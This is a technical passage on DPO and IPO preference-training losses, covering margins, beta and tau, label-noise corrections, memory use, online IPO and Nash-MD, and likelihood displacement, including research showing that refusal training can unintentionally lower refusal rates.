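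Developers also use low learning rates and few passes over the data. By default, Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop with batches of 64 pairs and raised the learning rate gradually to one millionth over the first 150 steps. At that batch size, one pass over the 170,000 dialogues in Anthropic's collection takes about 2,700 steps. Stopping after one pass, as Pant did with OPT-350M, leaves the margin between preferred and rejected responses in most pairs far smaller than longer training on the same loss would eventually make it.

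An experiment with a small model provides some evidence that such limits are enough. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the pairs and always ranked the same two continuations in the same order, so the labels were as one-sided as possible. DPO still reached high rewards at a low KL divergence. It also achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the classifier's true scores. However, the task was simple and its labels contained no mistakes. In a dialogue experiment with Pythia-2.8B, the researchers saw a slight decline later in training and asked whether over-optimisation had caused it.

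Hu and colleagues accept that limits such as early stopping keep the policy near the reference model, but object that these limits break DPO's equivalence to RLHF. That equivalence assumes that the policy can take any form and that training finds the exact minimum. Once a developer restricts the policy, the DPO loss and the RLHF objective can have different solutions. In a toy problem, Hu and colleagues added the same penalty on the policy to both methods. The two policies were almost identical without the penalty and differed more as it grew.

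How much this matters depends on why one uses DPO. A developer who only wants a model that refuses more often can judge the trained model directly, and Hu and colleagues agree that DPO often works well. They also derive its loss from a statistical argument unrelated to RLHF, to show that a loss can be useful whatever its origin. But a developer who stops training early can't claim that the model makes the trade-off between reward and KL divergence specified by $\beta$, because that trade-off now depends on the stopping point and the learning rate, and no formula gives their best values.

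### Label smoothing and related corrections

Label smoothing changes the loss itself. It assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong and mixes in the loss for the reversed pair, as *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) sets out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x,y^+,y^-) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x,y^-,y^+)$$

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) credits this version, conservative DPO, to Mitchell (2023). For a pair with one label, it has the same effect as a vote with $p = 1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the best margin is 22. Above that, the gradient reverses and narrows the margin.

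Label smoothing makes the optimal margin finite, but it can still be very large. In the email example, a margin of 22 makes the refusal about 485 million times likelier than the harmful answer. Smoothing also sets the same target margin for every pair. If only 60% of labellers would refuse some borderline request, the right margin is about 4, but with one label and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the target is still 22. The developer now assumes 90% agreement instead of a false 100%, but the 90% isn't based on any information about the particular pair.

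Robust DPO, the alternative in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x,y^+,y^-) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x,y^-,y^+)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

and suggests that values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation. Averaged over many labels with the assumed error rate, the wrong labels cancel out and the loss equals the one that clean labels would give. This corrects the bias from wrong labels but does nothing to limit the margin. For a single-label pair with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the weight falls from 0.625 at the start towards 0.125 and never reaches zero, so the loss keeps widening the margin at a steady rate. A developer who wants a bounded margin and picks robust DPO because of its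 name would make the problem worse.

Other methods try to treat pairs differently from one another. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) scales each pair's gradient by the strength of the preference, so that a pair with 95% agreement has almost its full effect and one with 55% has little. This requires an estimate of agreement for every pair, which single labels can't provide. PerpCorrect, one of several methods listed in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), looks for reversed labels by comparing the perplexity of the two answers under a language model. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for overconfidence when the preference signal is weak, and reports more robust results than existing DPO variants on standard benchmarks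 and a public health task.

### What beta does and does not control

In RLHF, $\beta$ weights the penalty for moving away from the reference model, whereas in DPO it sets how large a margin corresponds to a given strength of preference. When labellers disagree, a larger $\beta$ brings the best policy closer to the reference, as the table shows. When each pair has a single label, $\beta$ has no effect on the final optimum, but it can affect a run that stops early. Hu and colleagues note that trained policies tend to stay closer to the reference model as $\beta$ increases, and attribute this to the implicit limits of training.

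$\beta$ affects a short run in two ways, because it appears twice in the gradient. It multiplies the whole expression, so at the start a $\beta$ of 0.5 pushes five times as hard as one of 0.1. A larger $\beta$ also makes the weight fall faster as the margin grows. At a margin of 6, the push is already weaker with $\beta = 0.5$ than with $\beta = 0.1$, at 0.024 against 0.035. RMSprop and Adam largely cancel the difference in overall scale, which leaves the faster decline as the main effect. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 for most tasks and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts, and report doing little tuning.

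$\beta$ also does not fix the KL divergence during training. Raheja and Pochhi explain that DPO satisfies the KL constraint only at the optimum, so nothing enforces it before then. PPO applies the KL penalty to answers the policy has just generated, whereas the DPO loss depends only on the two answers in each pair. In the worked example, both answers became less likely, and the loss is the same whether the lost probability went to better refusals or to nonsense.

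Two DPO runs with the same $\beta$ can therefore end at very different distances from the reference model if one lasts longer. To compare them fairly, researchers can estimate the KL divergence from answers sampled from each trained policy. In the film-review experiment, Rafailov and colleagues plotted reward against measured KL divergence instead of comparing runs by their settings.

### Running DPO on a small model

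Memory is often the main constraint on a small-model experiment. For a model with 1 billion parameters, at four bytes per number, full DPO training has to hold:

- the policy's weights (4 GB)
- one gradient per weight (4 GB)
- the optimiser's running averages (4 GB for RMSprop, 8 GB for Adam)
- the reference model's weights (4 GB)
- the activations, which are intermediate results that the network keeps for both answers until it has computed the gradient

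The first four items take 16 or 20 GB, and the activations grow with the length of the answers and the number of pairs in a batch. SFT needs everything except the reference model, and processes one answer per prompt instead of two. PPO also needs a reward model and a network that predicts future reward, which has its own gradients and running averages. These two models would roughly double the total if both were as large as the policy.

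In offline training, a developer can avoid keeping the reference model in memory. The loss uses only the model's log-probabilities for the two answers in each pair, and neither the answers nor the reference model change during training. The developer can therefore compute these numbers in one pass over the data before training and save them. For 170,000 pairs, they take up less than 2 megabytes. This does not work for online DPO, because the policy keeps producing new answers that the reference model must score.

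LoRA saves more memory. It needs gradients and running averages only for the small added matrices. Switching those matrices off turns the policy back into the frozen model, which can serve as the reference, so one copy of the weights is enough. The 1-billion-parameter model then needs a little over 4 GB plus activations. The frozen model works as the reference only if its weights already include the SFT stage. Otherwise, the developer would measure the margin from the raw pretrained model.

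Lambert suggests starting with a run on about 1,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public set of AI-labelled comparisons, and tracking the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers separately, along with the margin between them. The margin should grow without the model's sample answers deteriorating, so someone has to read the samples. He also recommends varying the data before trying another loss, because results usually depend more on the data than on small differences between objectives.

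## Identity preference optimisation (IPO)

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues released IPO in October 2023. Its loss sets a finite target for the margin and penalises the policy for overshooting it.

### A general objective

RLHF first converts preferences into rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues skip that step and write the objective in terms of the preference probability itself:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\; y'\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big] \;-\; \tau\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

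The policy generates the answer $y$, and the opposing answer $y'$ comes from $\mu$, the distribution that produced the answers in the data. $\Psi$ can be any non-decreasing function, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, like $\beta$ in RLHF.

Setting $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$ gives DPO. This $\Psi$ inverts the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model, so it turns the preference probability into the reward difference $r(y) - r(y')$. Averaged over the opposing answers $y'$, this difference is $r(y)$ minus a constant, so the objective has the same best policy as RLHF, and therefore as DPO.

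This $\Psi$ grows without limit as the labellers approach unanimous agreement, which is why the best margin in DPO becomes infinite when they all agree.

IPO uses the identity function, $\Psi(q) = q$. The first term of the objective is then the policy's win rate, the probability that a labeller prefers its answer to one drawn from $\mu$. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always has an effect, whereas DPO's unbounded implicit reward can outweigh it, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains. IPO also doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model, because each answer has a win rate even when preferences are circular.

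### From win rates to a squared loss

For a fixed $\mu$, IPO is RLHF with a particular reward, the win rate of a single answer:

$$g(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]$$

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) presents IPO in this form, with the reference model supplying the opposing answers. A developer could train a model to predict $g$ and then run PPO, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues wanted a loss that works directly on pairs, as DPO's does. The best policy has the same form as in the DPO derivation, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{g/\tau}$. The normalising constant again cancels between two answers to the same prompt, so the best margin between them is

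$$m^*(y,y') = \frac{g(x,y) - g(x,y')}{\tau}$$

The obvious loss is the squared difference between the policy's margin and this one. But nobody knows the win rates, because a data set records votes between particular pairs and not how each answer would fare against all the others. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the votes are enough. Let $I(y,y')$ be 1 if the labeller preferred $y$ and 0 otherwise. Putting $I$ in place of the difference in win rates changes the expected loss only by a constant:

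$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\left[\left(m(y,y') - \frac{I(y,y')}{\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

The replacement is wrong for a single pair. If one of two equally common answers always beats the other, the vote is 1, but their win rates are 0.75 and 0.25 (counting an answer against itself as half a win), a difference of only 0.5. The errors cancel over the whole data set because the margin is a term for $y$ minus a term for $y'$, and both answers are drawn independently from the same distribution. Each answer's votes therefore average to its win rate.

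Every labelled pair enters this loss twice, once in each order. With the preferred answer first, the vote is 1 and the target is $1/\tau$. With the rejected answer first, the vote is 0 and the target is 0. The average of the two squares is, apart from a constant, a single square centred halfway between the targets:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(m - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

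Other versions of the loss have the same minimum but a different scale. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives the loss as $(\tau m - \frac{1}{2})^2$, which is $\tau^2$ times as large. The code behind *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* uses a version $\tau$ times as large, which is $-m + \tau m^2$ after dropping the constant term. In this form, the first term pushes the margin up at a constant rate, and the second pulls it back more strongly as it grows. With $\tau = 0.1$, the gradients of the three versions differ by factors of 10 and 100, so a learning rate that suits one may not suit another, although optimisers such as Adam largely cancel the difference.

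Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also prove that the expected loss has only one minimum, provided that $\mu$ can produce exactly the answers that the reference model can. If $\mu$ never produces some answer, infinitely many policies minimise the loss, because no comparison constrains that answer's probability. A real data set contains only a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

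### The email example with a target of 5

With $\tau = 0.1$, the target margin is 5. The email pair starts at a margin of 0, where the loss is 25. The refusal's log-probability starts 2 below the harmful answer's, so it is 3 above at the target margin, where the refusal is about 20 times as likely as the harmful answer.

In the DPO example, training had reached a margin of $m = 6$. At that margin, the IPO loss is 1 and its derivative, $2(m-5)$, is 2. Because the derivative is positive, the next step narrows the margin, whereas DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ would keep widening it.

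If a fraction $p$ of the labellers prefers the refusal, the average loss for the pair is $p(m-5)^2 + (1-p)(m+5)^2$. Its minimum is at $m = 5(2p-1)$, or $(2p-1)/(2\tau)$ for any $\tau$:

| Labellers who prefer the refusal | Best DPO margin, $\beta = 0.1$ | Best IPO margin, $\tau = 0.1$ | Refusal's odds against the harmful answer under IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.14 to 1 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 | 2.7 to 1 |
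| 90% | 22.0 | 4 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 | 18 to 1 |
| 100% | infinite | 5 | 20 to 1 |

The difference matters most when a few labellers agree by chance. If 80% of all labellers would prefer the refusal but everyone in the sample does, IPO's target rises only from 3 to 5, while DPO's becomes infinite.

Wrong labels still affect IPO, however. Its gradient grows in proportion to the distance from the target, with no ceiling. Suppose the policy has learned a margin of 5 on requests like the email one, and is then trained on a similar pair with the label reversed. Measured by that label, the margin is −5, and the gradient is twice as large as on an untrained pair. In DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, it would be only about a quarter larger. The advantage of IPO is that the correct labels start to raise the margin again as soon as it drops below 5, and the opposing gradients balance at the margin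 in the table.

### The toy experiments

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested these ideas without a language model, on problems with two to four possible answers and no prompt. They solved the simplest case by hand. In it, one answer always beats the other, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%. DPO gives the winner a probability of 100% whatever the value of $\tau$, which replaces $\beta$ here. IPO gives the winner a probability of $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$, which is 99.3% for $\tau = 0.1$, 62% for $\tau = 1$ and 51% for $\tau = 10$.

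In experiments on the three-answer problem where DPO put all its probability on the top answer, IPO avoided doing so when $\tau$ was large. If the reference policy is uniform, the IPO loss is lowest at probabilities of about 45%, 32% and 23% for $\tau = 1$, and 96%, 3% and 0.1% for $\tau = 0.1$. IPO can therefore still produce a nearly one-sided policy, but only if the developer chooses a small $\tau$.

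*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* reports that, in the experiment where one answer never wins, IPO kept that answer's probability closer to the reference as $\tau$ grew, unlike DPO. The data set printed for this experiment must contain a mistake, since it compares only the other two answers, and neither loss would then push the third answer's probability up or down. The reported result fits a data set in which the third answer lost a comparison.

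The last experiment had four answers with partly circular preferences. The fourth answer beat each of the others 75% of the time. The first beat the second 99% of the time but lost to the third 75% of the time. With $\tau = 0.1$, IPO favoured the fourth answer and DPO favoured the first, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute to the weight DPO gives to the 99% preference. This explanation is doubtful because, if all pairs are equally common, the exact minimum of the DPO loss makes each answer's average predicted win rate equal to its observed one, so DPO would also favour the fourth answer. The reported difference must come partly from how they sampled the pairs or trained the policy.

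The main point, that $\tau$ keeps its effect in IPO when $\beta$ loses it in DPO, follows from the calculations for unanimous labels and doesn't depend on these experiments. Those calculations provide little evidence about whether IPO trains better language models, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left for later work.

### One target for every pair

When each pair has a single label, IPO sets the same target for every pair. Nearly everyone might prefer the refusal in the email example, while only 55% prefer one of two polite answers to a cooking question. With $\tau = 0.1$, the target is 5 for both pairs, although the cooking pair's target would be 0.5 if it were calculated from the votes of a large group. The excess averages out only if the data also contain similar pairs with the opposite label and the model treats them alike.

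*Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) compares this target with the true difference in reward between the answers. IPO in effect sets that difference to 1/2 for every pair, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that 62% of people prefer the better answer. IPO therefore exaggerates weaker preferences and dampens stronger ones, and Rho argues that it can be too conservative on informative pairs. DPO on single labels can't distinguish clear pairs from doubtful ones either, but it can widen the margin further on pairs that the model learns easily.

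Rho's alternative first trains a reward model to estimate how strong each preference is. It then gives each pair its own weight in the DPO loss, raising the effective target for weak preferences and lowering it for strong ones. This method beat IPO on a summarisation task with a 7-billion-parameter model. But it needs the separate reward model that DPO and IPO were meant to avoid, and raising the target for weak preferences could amplify mistakes in their labels.

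The targets can conflict when a prompt has more than two answers. Suppose the email request also has a third answer, gibberish, which always loses. The IPO loss then has a target margin of 5 for each pair: refusal over harmful answer, harmful answer over gibberish, and refusal over gibberish. But if the first two margins are 5, the third must be 10, so all three targets can't be met. Training produces a compromise that gives more weight to the most common pairs.

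The compromise can leave the worse answer more likely. If 80% of the sampled answers are gibberish, 10% are refusals and 10% are harmful, the refusal has a win rate of 0.95 and the harmful answer 0.85. The best margin between them is then only 1, which leaves the harmful answer about 2.7 times likelier than the refusal, although every labeller prefers the refusal. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a general formula for the best IPO policy in terms of the preferences, the sampling distribution and the reference model. This conflict can arise within a prompt in UltraFeedback, which has four answers per prompt, but not in Anthropic's data, which has one pair per prompt.

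### When zero loss leaves the wrong answer on top

IPO's finite target limits how much training can correct. With $\tau = 0.5$, the target is 1. In the email pair, the refusal's log-probability started 2 below the harmful answer's, so the loss reaches zero when the refusal is still 1 behind. At that point the harmful answer is still $e$ times as likely, about 2.7, and the pair provides no further gradient.

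Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, give the general condition. Zero loss leaves the rejected answer likelier than the preferred one whenever

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)} < -\frac{1}{2\tau}$$

The left side is −2 for the email pair, so $\tau$ must be below 0.25 for the refusal to rank higher. They also show that, when the target is large enough, a loss of at most $(c + \frac{1}{2\tau})^2$ guarantees the right order, where $c$ is the left side. For the email pair with $\tau = 0.1$, this bound is $(-2+5)^2 = 9$, so the loss has to fall from 25 to 9.

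The condition is harder to meet when labellers disagree, because disagreement shrinks the best margin. With $\tau = 0.1$, the best margin exceeds 2 only if more than 70% of the labellers prefer the refusal. If 60% do, the best margin is 1 and the harmful answer stays ahead, even though most labellers prefer the refusal. With DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, the best margin would be about 4, which would put the refusal ahead.

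Lowering $\tau$ helps the difficult pairs at the expense of the others. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by 20, as can easily happen with long answers, $\tau$ must be below 0.025. The target is then above 20 for every pair. If two answers started out equally likely, the preferred one would end up at least 485 million times likelier, which is the kind of overconfidence IPO was meant to prevent. Chen and colleagues suggest giving each pair its own target, based on how strongly the reference model favours the wrong answer. For example, a target of $3$ plus the reference model's lead for the rejected answer would make every preferred answer about 20 times likelier than its rival. This rule would move the policy furthest from the reference model on the pairs where the reference model most strongly favours the rejected answer, so it gives up some of IPO's restraint.

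DPO has no fixed target to stop it early, but Chen and colleagues found that it also rarely corrects a wrong ranking of two responses. The models they tested included GPT-2 and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO, like DPO, constrains only the gap between the two answers and not the probability of each. If the refusal's log-probability fell from −20 to −40 and the harmful answer's from −18 to −43, the margin would be exactly 5 and the loss zero, but the policy would almost never write either answer.

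### Summing or averaging over tokens

The derivation of IPO uses the summed log-probability of the whole answer. Code can instead divide the sum by the number of tokens, which changes the effect of $\tau$. For two answers of 50 tokens each and $\tau = 0.1$, the target becomes an average margin of 5 per token, or a summed margin of 250. Averaging therefore weakens the restraint fiftyfold at this length, and the developer would have to raise $\tau$ to 5 to restore a summed target of 5.

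No adjustment of $\tau$ makes the two versions equivalent when the answers differ in length. Suppose the refusal has 10 tokens and the harmful instructions have 100. Raising the refusal's log-probability by 5 adds 0.5 to the averaged margin, while lowering the instructions' log-probability by 5 adds only 0.05. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) describes the same effect in DPO, where dividing by length reduces the gradient of long answers. For safety data with short refusals and long harmful answers, averaging would therefore train the model more to raise the probability of the refusals and less to lower that of the harmful answers.

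One reason to average over length is that DPO often teaches models to write answers longer than any in the data. Zhao and colleagues found that dividing by length in DPO shortened the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model. They list IPO among the methods that do not normalise for length, which matches its published loss. A developer who averages in IPO may still get a useful model, but it will not be the one that maximises the win rate minus the KL penalty, because that result concerns whole answers.

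Averaging also affects which answer ranks higher. Suppose a 10-token refusal has a log-probability of −20 and a 100-token set of instructions has one of −150. The model is far more likely to write that exact refusal, but the instructions have the higher average, −1.5 per token against −2. Chen and colleagues warn that rankings by average may mean little in practice, since it is unclear how to sample answers from a length-normalised likelihood. A published value of $\tau$ is therefore hard to reuse without knowing whether the code sums or averages the log-probabilities.

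### Online IPO and Nash-MD

Standard IPO trains the policy to beat a fixed opponent, the distribution $\mu$ that produced the data. This can be a poor goal when preferences are circular. Suppose answers come in three styles, where A always beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the data consist mostly of B, then A has the highest win rate and IPO with a small $\tau$ will favour it heavily, although C beats A every time.

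In the online version, the policy generates both answers, $y$ and $y'$, and a trained preference model estimates the probability $p$ that $y$ is better. The loss includes the pair in both orders, weighted by $p$ and $1-p$. It is therefore minimised at a margin of $(2p-1)/(2\tau)$, as with a divided vote, so a doubtful pair no longer gets the same target as a clear one. This depends on how realistic the preference model's estimates are.

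*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* shows that the gradient of online IPO is zero only when the policy satisfies

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]\right)$$

This is the formula for the best offline policy with $\mu$ replaced by the policy itself. It describes a Nash equilibrium, where neither of two players can gain by changing strategy alone. Each player chooses a policy, and its score is that policy's win rate against the other player's policy, minus a penalty for its own distance from the reference model, plus the other player's penalty. With the three circular styles and a uniform reference model, the equilibrium gives each style a probability of one third.

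Munos and colleagues had already proposed Nash-MD, a reinforcement learning method that looks for such an equilibrium. In one setting of Nash-MD, the policy plays against its current self, and the expected update points in the same direction as that of online IPO. Nash-MD estimates this update by adjusting the probability of one answer at a time, while online IPO adjusts the probabilities of both answers in the pair, which can make its estimates less noisy.

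Nash-MD can also draw the opposing answers from a blend of the policy and the reference model. IPO-MD extends IPO by drawing both answers from this blend, and it has the same stationary point as Nash-MD with the same blend. Nobody can sample exactly from a blend of distributions over whole answers, so the researchers mixed the two models' scores for each next token instead. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* later built a safety-training method on IPO-MD.

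Online DPO lacks this link to the game. With only two possible answers, online DPO and online IPO have different solutions unless labellers are evenly split. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the RLHF policy is still a stationary point of online DPO, so using online DPO has no theoretical disadvantage for a developer who trusts that model.

The researchers tested these methods on summarisation with a 770-million-parameter policy. They also needed a 3-billion-parameter preference model trained on 92,820 human comparisons, so online IPO loses much of the offline version's simplicity. When they varied $\tau$, IPO and DPO behaved similarly at small values, but IPO's score fell much faster at large ones, as expected from its stronger restraint. Stronger restraint also made online IPO take longer to reach its best score.

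A $\tau$ of 1 worked best for online IPO among the tested values, which ranged from 0.1 to 10. With summed log-probabilities, this value is very restrictive, because at the equilibrium training can change the relative odds of any two summaries by at most a factor of $e$. With log-probabilities averaged over 20 tokens, the same limit on the averaged margin would allow a factor of $e^{20}$, about 485 million.

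## Failures that DPO and IPO share

The DPO and IPO losses depend on the policy only through the margin, so both can improve while the preferred answer becomes less likely. In the earlier DPO example, the refusal's log-probability fell by 2, which left it with about 14% of its starting probability. The margin still grew because the harmful answer's log-probability fell by 8.

IPO's fixed target doesn't prevent this, because it limits only the gap between the two answers. If training overshoots the target, IPO narrows the gap by pushing the refusal down and the harmful answer up, which can itself make the refusal less likely.

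### Why the preferred answer can fall

Below IPO's target, both losses push the preferred answer up and the rejected answer down. The preferred answer can still fall, because the same parameters produce both. If $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, a small step changes them by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(y^+\mid x)\approx \eta w\,\big(\|g^+\|^2 - g^+\!\cdot g^-\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\approx \eta w\,\big(g^+\!\cdot g^- - \|g^-\|^2\big)$$

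where $\eta$ is the step size and $w$ is the strength of the push, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ in DPO and $2(\frac{1}{2\tau}-m)$ in IPO. The preferred answer falls whenever $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ is larger than $\|g^+\|^2$. This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is longer. For example, let $\|g^+\|^2$ be 1, $\|g^-\|^2$ be 11 and $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ be 3. With $\eta w = 1$, the refusal changes by $1-3=-2$ and the harmful answer by $3-11=-8$, which are exactly the changes in the email example.

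The choice of loss affects these formulas only through $w$, which is positive in DPO and also in IPO until the margin reaches its target. Replacing DPO with IPO can therefore make the fall smaller or end it sooner, but it doesn't change the direction of a step on a single pair.

The lost probability has to go to other answers. Together, the two exact strings in the email example start with only about 17 billionths of the total probability, so the effect on the model's behavior depends on what happens to the probability of similar answers. Suppose a model refuses 80% of the time. If every refusal shrinks to 14% of its original probability, the refusal rate drops to about 11%. If the lost probability moves to refusals worded differently, the rate stays at 80%.

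### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while training reduces the loss. The paper calls the displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Earlier researchers had blamed limited model capacity, interactions between training examples or the initial SFT stage. Razin and colleagues tested these explanations by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. The prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement, and one word, such as "No", was preferred to another, such as "Never". Each run took 100 steps, and they repeated it with up to ten different prompts. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability between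 any two steps, averaged over runs, for the two small models:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | 0.89 to 0.74 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | 0.88 to 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | 0.07 to 0.06 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | 0.62 to 0.59 |

When the model was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. Displacement also occurred in models that skipped the SFT stage, so it can happen without any of the causes proposed earlier. The preferred response's probability mostly fell less with IPO, but this may not be due to the loss, because IPO used a learning rate ten times lower to keep training stable.

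Some of these falls were temporary. In OLMo-1B with DPO, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 40 percentage points on average after 5 steps, but after 25 steps that of lower-case "no" had risen by 90. In Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" dipped but ended the 100 steps 84 points above where it began. A preference loss can therefore push probability towards the opposite answer, but a longer run may undo the shift.

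The explanation lies in how the network scores tokens. It turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden state, and scores each token by the inner product of that vector with the token's own output vector. A training step moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's output vector minus the rejected token's. In a two-dimensional example, the preferred token "No" might be (1, 1), the rejected token "Never" (2, 0) and a third token, "Yes", (−1, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1). Adding this difference to the hidden state raises the score of "Yes" by 2, leaves "No" unchanged and lowers "Never" by 2, because the subtraction has removed the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share. Razin and colleagues prove that in this one-token case the preferred answer's probability can't fall if the hidden state is frozen and only the output vectors train.

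For longer answers, they derive a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred answer, and $H^-$ the same for the rejected one:

$$\text{CHES} = H^+\!\cdot H^- - \|H^+\|^2$$

This has the same form as the condition for a fall, but uses summed hidden states instead of gradients, so a developer can compute it by running the model once over the data. The derivation simplifies a lot by treating hidden states as free parameters and setting certain coefficients to one, although only about 69% of them are positive in practice.

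The CHES score predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by this score and ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher a group's scores, the more the probability of its preferred answers fell, and in low-scoring groups it rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the fall, although earlier work had proposed it as the cause. Two answers can therefore share few words and still be similar enough in the model's representations to cause displacement.

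### Training on refusals that lowers the refusal rate

Razin and colleagues then tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, refuse more often. They took about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and sampled two answers to each from the model itself. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose between them.

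After one pass of DPO, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts dropped by similar amounts. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a request for steps a terrorist organisation could take to infiltrate a government agency. Gemma-2B-IT refused the request before DPO and complied afterwards.

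The models already refused most requests, so for over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals. Training then pushed one refusal down in favour of another, as when a model is trained to prefer "No" over "Never". The refusal rate dropped when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, and also when they trained only on pairs of two harmful non-refusals. The learning rate probably made the drop larger. They used 5e-6, the highest rate at which the loss still fell, compared with 1e-6 in the original DPO recipe.

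Their remedy was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, most of which had one refusal and one harmful answer. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the rate fell again when they kept more. Five per cent of 370 pairs is about 18, less than one batch of 32, so the filter also cuts training drastically. Less training could explain why the refusal rate didn't drop, but not why it rose.

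Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. At each step, the term adds $\eta\lambda\|g^+\|^2$ to the change in the preferred answer's log-probability, where $\lambda$ is the term's weight. In the numerical example above, the refusal stops falling once $\lambda$ reaches $2w$. At the start of DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, $w$ is 0.05, so a $\lambda$ of 0.1 is enough. Razin and colleagues ran IPO with $\tau = 0.01$, so $w$ starts at 100 and $\lambda$ would have to be 200. This explains why they set $\lambda$ to 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma under DPO, but to 1,000 for both under IPO. A developer who switches from DPO to IPO and keeps the old weight gets almost no protection against the drop.

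Later work has confirmed displacement and focused on preventing it. In vision-language models, *ACPO* (2026) found that the preferred answer's implicit reward under DPO rose briefly and then fell steadily. It constrains the two answers differently, so that the preferred answer's reward stays roughly stable and most of the change is in the rejected answer's. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance between distributions. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* looks for small parameter changes that make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, which directly prevents both from becoming less likely together.

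### Pushing down an unlikely answer

A rejected answer that is very different from anything the model would write can also harm the model. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. The training step lowers the rejected token's logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token's logit rises the most.

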